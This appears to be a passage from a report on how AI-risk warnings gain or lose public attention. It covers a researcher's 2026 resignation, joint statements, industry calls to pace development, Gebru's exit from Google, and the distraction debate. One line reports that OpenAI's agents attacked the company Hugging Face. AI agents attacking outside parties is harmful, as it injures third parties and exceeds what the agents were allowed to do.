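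The Matthew effect predicts that Leike would have got the attention. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks people were more receptive by September than they had been to earlier warnings, because of AI's progress in mathematics and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Paddo thinks the replies made the difference. After earlier resignations, the companies' staff had mostly kept quiet. This time Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct, that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence.

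The timing of the posts fits paddo's explanation. Hubinger replied 83 minutes after Coxon's thread began, early enough to have driven much of its spread, and his reply had 40.2 million views when Zeteo copied it, many more than the post he was quoting. Others from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic followed over the next day or two. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, promised readers that he and his colleagues were "actually just fucking scared". In Baert's terms, Coxon positioned himself as the man repeating in public what his colleagues said in private. They confirmed it within hours, so he could rely on their reputations without needing one of his own.

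Paddo follows the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in calling this a preference cascade, in which people hide an opinion until enough others voice it and then all speak at once. That is only partly right, because the worry was already public. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a public statement saying that development might outrun anyone's ability to control it. In September they stopped using careful language about the risk. The change in language can't be the whole explanation either, since Hubinger might have answered Leike the same way in 2024 and drawn little attention.

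Coxon also had some help from the press. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. Lambert describes him as stumbling into a powder keg, which can still be true, since he had arranged only one newspaper story but got a week on cable news.

Politicians responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI when Coxon resigned. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not told people what to do. Coxon's sixth post did suggest a temporary ban on making models more capable, but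 that is something for governments to do, and a frightened reader could reasonably have wanted more.

### Pooling reputations

People who sign a joint statement lend it their reputations. If a newspaper reader has a 10% chance of knowing and respecting any particular AI expert, and these chances are independent, the probability that she respects at least one of ten signatories is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Signing together also protects the experts, since it is hard to call all of them eccentric. But they have to agree on the wording, and usually the more they ask for, the fewer important people will sign.

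In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published the first big statement, a letter calling for little more than research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Hawking, Musk, Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did LeCun, who would have found little in it to dispute.

The Institute's next famous letter was much bolder. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, it called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Bengio and Russell headed the list of signatories, which eventually grew to more than 30,000, but the *New York Times* headline began "Elon Musk and Others", another example of the Matthew effect. No laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced an AI company of his own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic,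 still thinks that the idea made little sense in 2023. He argues that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones, and compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, took the opposite approach and published a one-sentence statement. The signatories agreed that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of AI wiping out humanity, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the *New York Times* that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. Because the statement contained no proposals to object to, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could sign it with Hinton and Bengio. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president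 of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address, and in November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. The statement surely helped make extinction a subject that officials could mention, but it did not commit the companies to any action.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. These conditions allowed people who wanted a permanent ban to sign alongside people who only wanted a delay. The organisers also sought a wide range of signatories, who included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Over 100,000 members of the public also signed. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not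 sign, although all three had signed the sentence about extinction.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, was signed only by people inside the AI industry. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that companies close to automating AI research might lose the ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country could risk slowing down alone. They asked Washington to back international work on "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not say when those tools should be used, so someone who wanted AI to develop faster for now could have signed in good faith.

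John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge". Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Researchers at two rival companies may each privately want to slow down, but neither can act on that while believing the other would race ahead. Signing the same statement makes it harder for either company to tell its staff that nobody else is interested in slowing down, though the companies remain rivals.

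| Statement | Prominent signatories | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Bengio, Russell, Musk | Pause the largest training runs for six months | No laboratory paused |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Von der Leyen quoted it, and Britain held a summit |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, Bannon | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met | No prohibition |
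| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Amodei, chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI | US support for tools to slow development | Company heads took up the idea in September |

The last column lists events that followed the statements, but the statements may not have caused any of them. Britain's summit, for example, came a year after ChatGPT's release, when ministers had other reasons to think about AI.

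### The company heads' call to slow down

On Saturday 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Berkowitz (2026) reported the day's responses in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's previous calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work.

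The four pooled their reputations without signing a common text. Amodei wrote 3,800 words and the three others endorsed them in a line or two, so it was unclear how much they had agreed to. He proposed that each company first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this could be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

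David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, replied that if the companies meant it, they could slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, it was either an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to get rules written in their own favour. His challenge is a good test of the first step, which a company can take alone, but it is less fair to the second, because the argument for coordination is that a company that slows down alone loses its place to a less careful one.

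In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He added that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the administration and AI companies, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He also outlined possible legislation, including speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without people in control. The companies had not agreed on what pace would count as slow.

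Coxon probably affected the date of the essay more than its content. Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", but the essay gives two other reasons for the change of mind, the speed at which AI was beginning to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei had also signed the employees' statement in July. Berkowitz adds that data centers were unpopular and that the midterm elections were 51 days away.

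### Opening the debate and narrowing it

Defenders of famous people's influence can point to the events of September. Within 72 hours of Coxon's first post, Zeteo had collected warnings from nine AI researchers and executives, including him, and asked the other eight what had taken them so long. Some legislators began talking about extinction for the first time. Hawking and Hinton had done something similar on a smaller scale by making it respectable for less prominent people to say what they thought. Attention to extinction also does not seem to reduce concern about present harms, at least in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines.

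Critics reply that prominent people draw attention mainly to their own concerns. A few days after the pause letter, Timnit Gebru and three colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, objected that the letter's signatories dwelt on imaginary future minds and ignored exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Lambert had expected more people to start taking AI safety seriously but had not known which opinions they would pick up. In September 2026 he complained that these included "some of the most extreme views of risk". This matters because famous people are unrepresentative of AI researchers, few of whom told O'Donovan and colleagues that existential risk worried them most.

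Amodei (2026) made a version of this complaint himself in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January. He wrote that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top". He said they used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and he thought a backlash was inevitable. He blamed sensational social media accounts but named nobody. An outsider might wonder how to tell the people he considers sensible from the others, since he and Hubinger have both now said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe.

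Sometimes the press, rather than the expert, narrows a warning. In early November, Hinton gave a broad one. TechRadar's *'It might be that we would have been better off'* reports that he talked about AI shutting down financial systems or causing power cuts, "a huge gap between rich and poor", and society being torn apart. Ten days later, the headline of Burne (2026), *'Godfather of AI' warns humanity could be 'toast'*, was about losing control of the machines. An editor with room for one sentence will usually choose the threat to human survival, and a reader who sees only headlines could easily conclude that Hinton never mentions inequality.

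Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, has the most convincing example of narrowing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei runs the leading company, which is preparing to sell shares to the public. Two of Amodei's three steps do depend on governments, and he wants outsiders watching his own staff, but he still chose the question under debate. The employees used the word "pacing" in July. Amodei made it the title of his essay in September, Altman used it two and a half hours later, and by November it was one of Amodei's five principles for legislation. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban. Five days after his resignation, Berkowitz described Sanders's plan for a pause as "the more extreme alternative".

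## Whose warnings receive less attention

Years before Hinton left Google, other researchers were warning about harms AI was already causing. Many of them were women, and some believe the public heard less from them because of who they were. The charge is serious but hard to test, because a good warning can also go unnoticed for reasons other than prejudice.

### Prejudice and other obstacles

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Fricker (2007) defines testimonial injustice as giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice, typically about her sex, race or class. Fricker's main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. An all-white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, of attacking a white girl, even though his lawyer has shown that the attacker led with his left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled. The jurors sincerely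 think Robinson is guilty because their prejudice stops them from believing him.

A listener who misjudges a speaker for reasons other than prejudice does not commit testimonial injustice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks a man up online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives little weight to his views on moral philosophy. The man is in fact an ethicist employed by a medical department. The first ethicist made a mistake, perhaps a careless one, but not out of prejudice.

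Suppose a researcher in Recife finds that a bank's software turns down too many people from poor districts. She publishes in Portuguese, her university has no press office, and the harm is a refusal rate a few points higher than it should be. If an editor in London reads her email and doubts her because she is Brazilian, that is testimonial injustice. If he never hears of her, he hasn't judged her. Prejudice might still explain why he never thought to look for experts in Brazil, but that would be much harder to detect.

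Her subject would count against her even with a fair-minded editor, because a refusal rate is hard to picture. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes an academic who said books about superintelligence "paint some very vivid pictures", which makes superintelligence easy to talk about but doesn't make it the greatest risk.

Fricker argues that credibility doesn't need to be shared out fairly, because a listener can believe everyone who deserves it. Attention is more limited, since a newspaper has only one front page. A researcher can therefore have the full trust of everyone who hears her and still get less attention than somebody more famous.

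### Timnit Gebru and "Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team and was one of the few Black women in the company's research division. She was known for a study with the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini that found facial-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for white men.

That autumn she and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises a draft. It warned that training the models used a lot of electricity, and that the benefits went to rich organisations while climate change hit poor communities hardest. It also warned that the models learned from too much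 internet text for anyone to check it for racist and sexist language, and that people could mistake the models' fluency for understanding. The draft called building ever larger language models a misdirected research effort. That argument has held up less well than the rest, since companies have built far more capable systems from such models.

Gebru and Google disagree about what happened next. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces her email to a group of women colleagues and an email to staff from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research.

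Gebru wrote that she had told the publicity and policy staff about the paper before starting it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Then she got about two hours' notice of a meeting, and her manager's manager told her to retract the paper within days. Her own manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she could not know who had written them. She sent a detailed reply and got no answer. She asked whether this was standard procedure or whether it "just happen[s] to people like me who are constantly dehumanized."

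Dean wrote that Google required two weeks for review, and that Gebru's team had shared the paper a day before the deadline and submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then found that it ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted, and had said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google declined the conditions and accepted what it called her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Google cut off her email while she was on holiday, before she had agreed on a leaving date.

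By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition supporting Gebru, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). NDTV reports that Dean later apologised for how he had handled her exit. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reports that Google finished an investigation in February without publishing its findings and dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, the same day. A source said Mitchell had been searching company emails for evidence to support Gebru. Google told VentureBeat that Mitchell had broken its code of conduct several times.

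Google may have wronged Gebru without committing testimonial injustice. Dean accepted that the paper "surveyed valid concerns", and a company that stops a warning because it is true and bad for business has believed the speaker. Gebru's complaint about the secret review is closer to testimonial injustice, because she describes managers who didn't think she was worth arguing with. The best evidence would be how Google treated similar papers by other people. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said reviewers had checked his papers only for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. But his papers may not have criticised an important product, so their subject could explain the difference. The unpublished investigation might have settled this.

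The dispute also gave the paper far more publicity than most conference papers get. In that respect, Google's attempt to stop it failed.

### The complaint of 2023

On 2 May 2023 Hinton was on the front page of the *New York Times*. Mitchell told Fortune (2023) that it was "a privilege" to be able to skip over discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography of women and worry about something further off. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who ran the messaging service Signal, told Fast Company Middle East that the people with the earliest and most concrete concerns had generally been women, particularly women of colour. She mocked the public's reaction to Hinton as "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true". Fricker would call this extra trust in Hinton a credibility excess, which she doesn't normally count as an injustice.

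Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as his own. Asked about this in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), he stood by his ranking but said that bias and discrimination were happening now and that people needed to confront them urgently. He said he had not commented on Gebru's departure at the time because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it.

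The women were right that they had spoken first. Whether prejudice explains the difference in attention is less clear, because Hinton had a Turing Award and good timing, and he was predicting something much more dramatic. Gebru had also received plenty of press coverage in 2020, and Buolamwini met privately with President Biden in the summer of 2023. Journalists had mentioned women among leading academics roughly in proportion to their numbers. But very few leading academics were women, and prejudice earlier in women's careers could be one reason.

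### Data workers and researchers outside the richest countries

Hardly anyone treats data workers as experts on AI, though they know things about it that few professors do. They label the examples that AI systems learn from and check what the systems produce. Rolling Stone India reports that some workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour for watching or reading about murder, rape and child abuse, so that ChatGPT could learn what to avoid.

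Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted how often researchers write about these workers. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. The model classified 4,226 papers as mainly about ethics, meaning harms that AI does to people and groups. Only 58 of these (1.4%) were mainly about labour and data work, and 42 (1.0%) took the perspective of the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Each paper could have only one main topic, so others may have discussed these subjects in passing.

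The figures classify papers by topic, not by author, so a Kenyan researcher's paper on privacy would count as a privacy paper. There is even less evidence on who speaks, partly because researchers have studied the same few countries. Pew invited only people living in the United States to take its expert survey, and the main counts of quoted sources cover British and American news.

Allaham and colleagues' 27-country study included African and Asian outlets. Of all regions, African outlets gave the most space to social harms such as lost work and political deception (55.6% of articles on harm) and the least to existential risk. But the study collected only articles in English, so it would have missed warnings in Swahili or Portuguese.

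*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither talk of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms describes the dangers to the Global South well. It cites the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered even before language models, and predicts that AI-driven manipulation will have much greater consequences in countries like Kenya. If this is right, adding a few more Western critics of present harms to the debate would still leave these dangers poorly described.

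### The claim that extinction distracts

Many critics in 2023 said that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, argued that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. It said that a reckless or malicious person using AI could probably do whatever a rogue machine might do, and do it sooner. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* added that work on present problems would also help prevent long-term ones.

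Unlike these arguments about what deserves priority, the distraction claim is about cause and effect, so it could be false even if present harms do deserve priority. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the claim from press articles. In this version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. If it does all this, the argument goes, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

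Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the effect on investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could easily have caused both the investment and the alarm. More investment might also fund work on present harms. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the objection is sound. It leaves the claim unproven but does not refute it.

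### Three experiments on readers

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on readers in 2024 in experiments using headlines. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June through Prolific, with samples balanced for sex and political ideology. Separate groups read about catastrophe, immediate harms and benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would be the same for each group.

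Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The catastrophic headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The table shows the effect of these headlines on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group, which read no headlines. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

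| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophic headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
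| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted readers, the effects should be negative, but six of the seven are positive. The June results are also precise enough to show that any distraction effect on those readers was tiny. The 95% range for the effect on impact, calculated from the published uncorrected p-values, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, and the ranges for the other two ten-point ratings go no lower.

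The fall of 0.42 in May differs from the June result by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the May participants were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen immediate harm, whereas the June participants rated all of them. Either difference might explain the gap, or the May result may be a chance finding of the kind that turns up when researchers run many tests.

None of the three ratings measures how worried people are or what they want governments to do first. A person could care less about biased software while still rating it just as likely and just as harmful. The comparison with a control group also leaves out the most plausible form of distraction, because the catastrophic headlines in the experiments were extra reading. On a real front page, they would replace something else, perhaps a story about biased software. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks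 More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### News space, research, money and legislation

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not settle whether extinction warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulation. The evidence is patchy, but most of it suggests that the warnings do not have a large effect.

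Up to October 2024, news stories about extinction were too rare to crowd out coverage of present harms by volume. Social harms appeared in 51% of the articles on AI harms that Allaham and colleagues collected, and harms to legal rights, such as privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 33%.

Silva found that safety research papers, those on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. They overtook ethics papers in 2025, but ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, and kept a roughly steady share of a fast-growing field. Safety research therefore did not grow by shrinking ethics research, though these counts can't rule out that ethics research would have grown faster without the competition.

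Silva argues that safety has nonetheless overshadowed ethics and defined its subject to exclude racial harm. Only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts, partly because the sorting normally put papers on social bias under ethics. Several studies found that filters and training meant to make models safer harmed speakers of African American English, yet even these appeared as ethics research. The two groups also work mostly apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers and found that 83.1% of the links in their network were within one group.

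Funders have also continued to support work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's new research institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, just after the warnings about extinction. The MacArthur Foundation and nine other foundations have since pledged $500 million over five years for AI that serves people and communities. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the first large round of grants, which was small compared with that pledge and included money for journalism and education. Without comparable figures for safety work, these amounts don't show which side is gaining.

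The best evidence for distraction comes from governments and companies. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies were already handling present harms. But President Biden's executive order, signed days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Silva reports that most companies' frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous have thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. A company might deal with discrimination under other policies, so the omission alone doesn't prove neglect.

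Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton critic of extinction warnings, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about how distraction affects individual opinion. He also said that safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's policy work, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

### The opposite complaint

People who worry about extinction from AI have often felt that they were the ones ignored. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk" from "the fringes of tech culture" and cited critics who thought it closer to religion than research.

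They had a point about universities. Silva counted about nine ethics papers for every safety paper published at leading conferences in 2020. Ethics researchers also had their own conferences, while the safety movement had grown up mostly outside academia. Over the whole period to 2025, only 28 safety papers were mainly about deceptive behaviour, dangerous capabilities, biological weapons or keeping control of AI. Silva defines safety narrowly, and work on understanding models may have the same motive, but these are small numbers for a danger that heads of AI companies have compared to nuclear war.

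Swoboda and colleagues noticed a different imbalance. Philosophers and computer scientists had argued in books and papers that AI poses an existential risk, while critics had mostly replied in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, where their arguments got little scrutiny. Each group could therefore find a type of publication in which the other seemed to have the advantage.

Readers who dismissed Hinton's warning because it sounded like a film did him no testimonial injustice, since they were judging his claim rather than him. They could still have missed something true. The same goes for an editor who drops a story about refusal rates because it is dull.

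## How people judge whether a warning is credible

A listener who can't check an expert's argument has to judge the expert instead. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) called this the novice/expert problem. He distinguished people who know a subject from those who only have a reputation for knowing it, and asked how an outsider could have good reasons to believe one expert over another.

Goldman suggested judging rival experts by five things: how well each answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what qualified judges think of each, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before. These don't help much with Hinton and LeCun. Both argue fluently, have eminent supporters, shared a Turing Award and have made bad predictions. LeCun has more obvious interests, since he worked for Meta until 2025 and then founded a company to build an alternative to language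 models, while Hinton left Google to speak freely.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that novices can't use these tests well in hard cases. A practised debater will sound better than an expert who seldom debates, and it takes inside knowledge of a field to tell whether experts who agree reached their views independently. Levy thinks the tests mostly help people extend trust they already have. Readers who trust Bengio will trust the people he recommends, but those who start by trusting a crank will be led to other cranks in the same way.

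### Boundary-work and kinds of expertise

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary-work" for arguments about who counts as a real scientist and what counts as real science. People use these arguments to win authority or deny it to others. His main example was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and popular lecturer. When Tyndall argued with clergymen, he stressed that science was useful and rested on observation. Engineers were at least as useful as scientists, so when he compared the two, he stressed that science sought knowledge for its own sake.

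People who argue about AI also draw boundaries around whose warnings are credible. Hawking's opponents could say that he had never built AI. Hinton has built it, so his opponents can say instead that he has never studied how societies adopt technology. Amodei drew a boundary too when he separated sensible worriers from those who sound religious. A boundary may be justified even when it suits the person drawing it, as the one that excluded Hawking was.

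Harry Collins and Robert Evans, also sociologists, wanted to determine who knows what without relying on titles. In work published from 2002 onward, they distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently with people who do. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and he tested the idea on himself by answering technical questions about their field. Nine physicists compared his answers with a specialist's. Seven couldn't tell which answers were his, and the other two guessed wrong.

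By this standard, a philosopher or journalist who has spent years talking to AI researchers may understand their arguments well without being able to train a model. By the same standard, a skilled engineer who has never spent time with labour economists has neither kind of expertise in unemployment.

### Predicting what AI will do to society

Skill in building AI is more relevant to some predictions than others. Machine-learning researchers study how training works, which partly determines whether a machine will hide its goals from its operators. The number of clerks who will lose their jobs also depends on managers, customers, unions and courts.

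Hinton's best-known failed forecast mixed the two kinds of prediction. He said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people "should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Software had become good at many image-reading tasks, but radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and perform procedures. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

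Hinton's mistake is a good reason to doubt the dates he predicts, and an even better reason to doubt his forecasts about jobs. It is a weaker reason to doubt his warnings about loss of control, which depends more on the machines themselves. Sceptics have been wrong too. In January 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations.

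Specialists in other fields have a poor record as well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts and found that the experts did no better within their specialties than outside them. Specialists may have a small advantage in forecasting technical progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists had given an 8.6% chance of this happening by 2025, and forecasters with excellent general records had given 2.3%.

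### Warnings as advertising

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. He mainly criticized academics and journalists who believed companies' boasts and then deplored the consequences. For example, a company says its software can read people's minds, and a critic warns of the end of privacy without checking whether the software works. Vice applied the idea to warnings of AI doom, writing that people say such things "when they're selling something".

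Scholars in the sociology of expectations, such as Harro van Lente, have argued that predictions about a technology help to bring it about. A bold prediction attracts money and staff, rivals invest because they are afraid of missing out, and engineers are then expected to deliver what was promised. A frightening prediction can have the same effect, because a machine that could end the world would have to be powerful, and investors may want a share in it. Two admirers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, went on to co-found OpenAI.

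Anthropic has clearly benefited from its reputation for worrying. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, called the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential in some ways the company's main selling point. After Coxon resigned, some people suspected a stunt to promote Anthropic's coming share sale. According to The State of AI, the timing made the suspicion understandable, but the theory did not fit the specifics well. Coxon's own words are hard to read as advertising. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes him saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly", which would attract few customers.

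Hype can't explain warnings from people with nothing to sell. Wiener gave his in 1959, when there was no AI industry to promote. And even if a company warns for publicity, its motive doesn't make the warning false.

*Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, describes a different complaint that Vinsel made later, in 2024, that critical researchers study fashionable technologies few people use yet and neglect things already hurting people. This was a fair objection to much writing about AI ten years ago, but many people have now encountered AI. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 American adults, 53% said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real.

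### Warnings as a bid for regulation

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, said in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with free, open models. David Sacks made a similar charge against Amodei in September 2026.

Suppose the law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on safety tests. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half and might have to close. The large company could therefore gain from the rule despite the cost.

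But people can profit from a rule that is also a good idea. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. A supporter who stands to profit is a reason to read the details of a rule, such as whether it exempts small firms, but doesn't prove the other supporters wrong. The charge of self-interest doesn't fit Hinton or Bengio well, since neither runs a company that would gain from shutting out start-ups.

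### When experts disagree

Many people treat disagreement among experts as a reason to ignore the question. If a listener hears one expert put the chance of disaster at 10% and another put it at zero, and trusts them equally, her estimate should be about 5%. To get it below 1%, she would have to be more than 90% sure that the second expert was right, and someone who can't follow the argument has no basis for that much confidence.

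This kind of averaging is weak because anyone can move the result by naming a large number. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of this risk mean little because there are no past cases to check them against. That is a good reason not to take an estimate of 5% literally, and it applies equally to an estimate of zero.

Counting the experts on each side is also risky. Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add nothing to his credibility if they would agree with him whatever he said. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that the principle behind this argument is not true in general. For example, if a doctor defers to a colleague because the colleague's diagnoses have kept turning out right, her agreement gives a patient some evidence, although it isn't independent. The people who sign joint statements about AI are probably somewhere between blind followers and independent judges.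 Many have read the same papers and worked in the same few laboratories, so a thousand signatures are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate investigations, but stronger evidence than one.

### Manufactured doubt

Some researchers make the opposite accusation, that industry plays down the danger in order to delay regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, compare recent calls for more evidence with tobacco and fossil-fuel companies' methods of delaying regulation. They invite readers to guess the sources of three quotations that are hard to tell apart, each asking for more evidence before the government acts. The quotations came from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and members of Congress writing about an AI bill in 2024.

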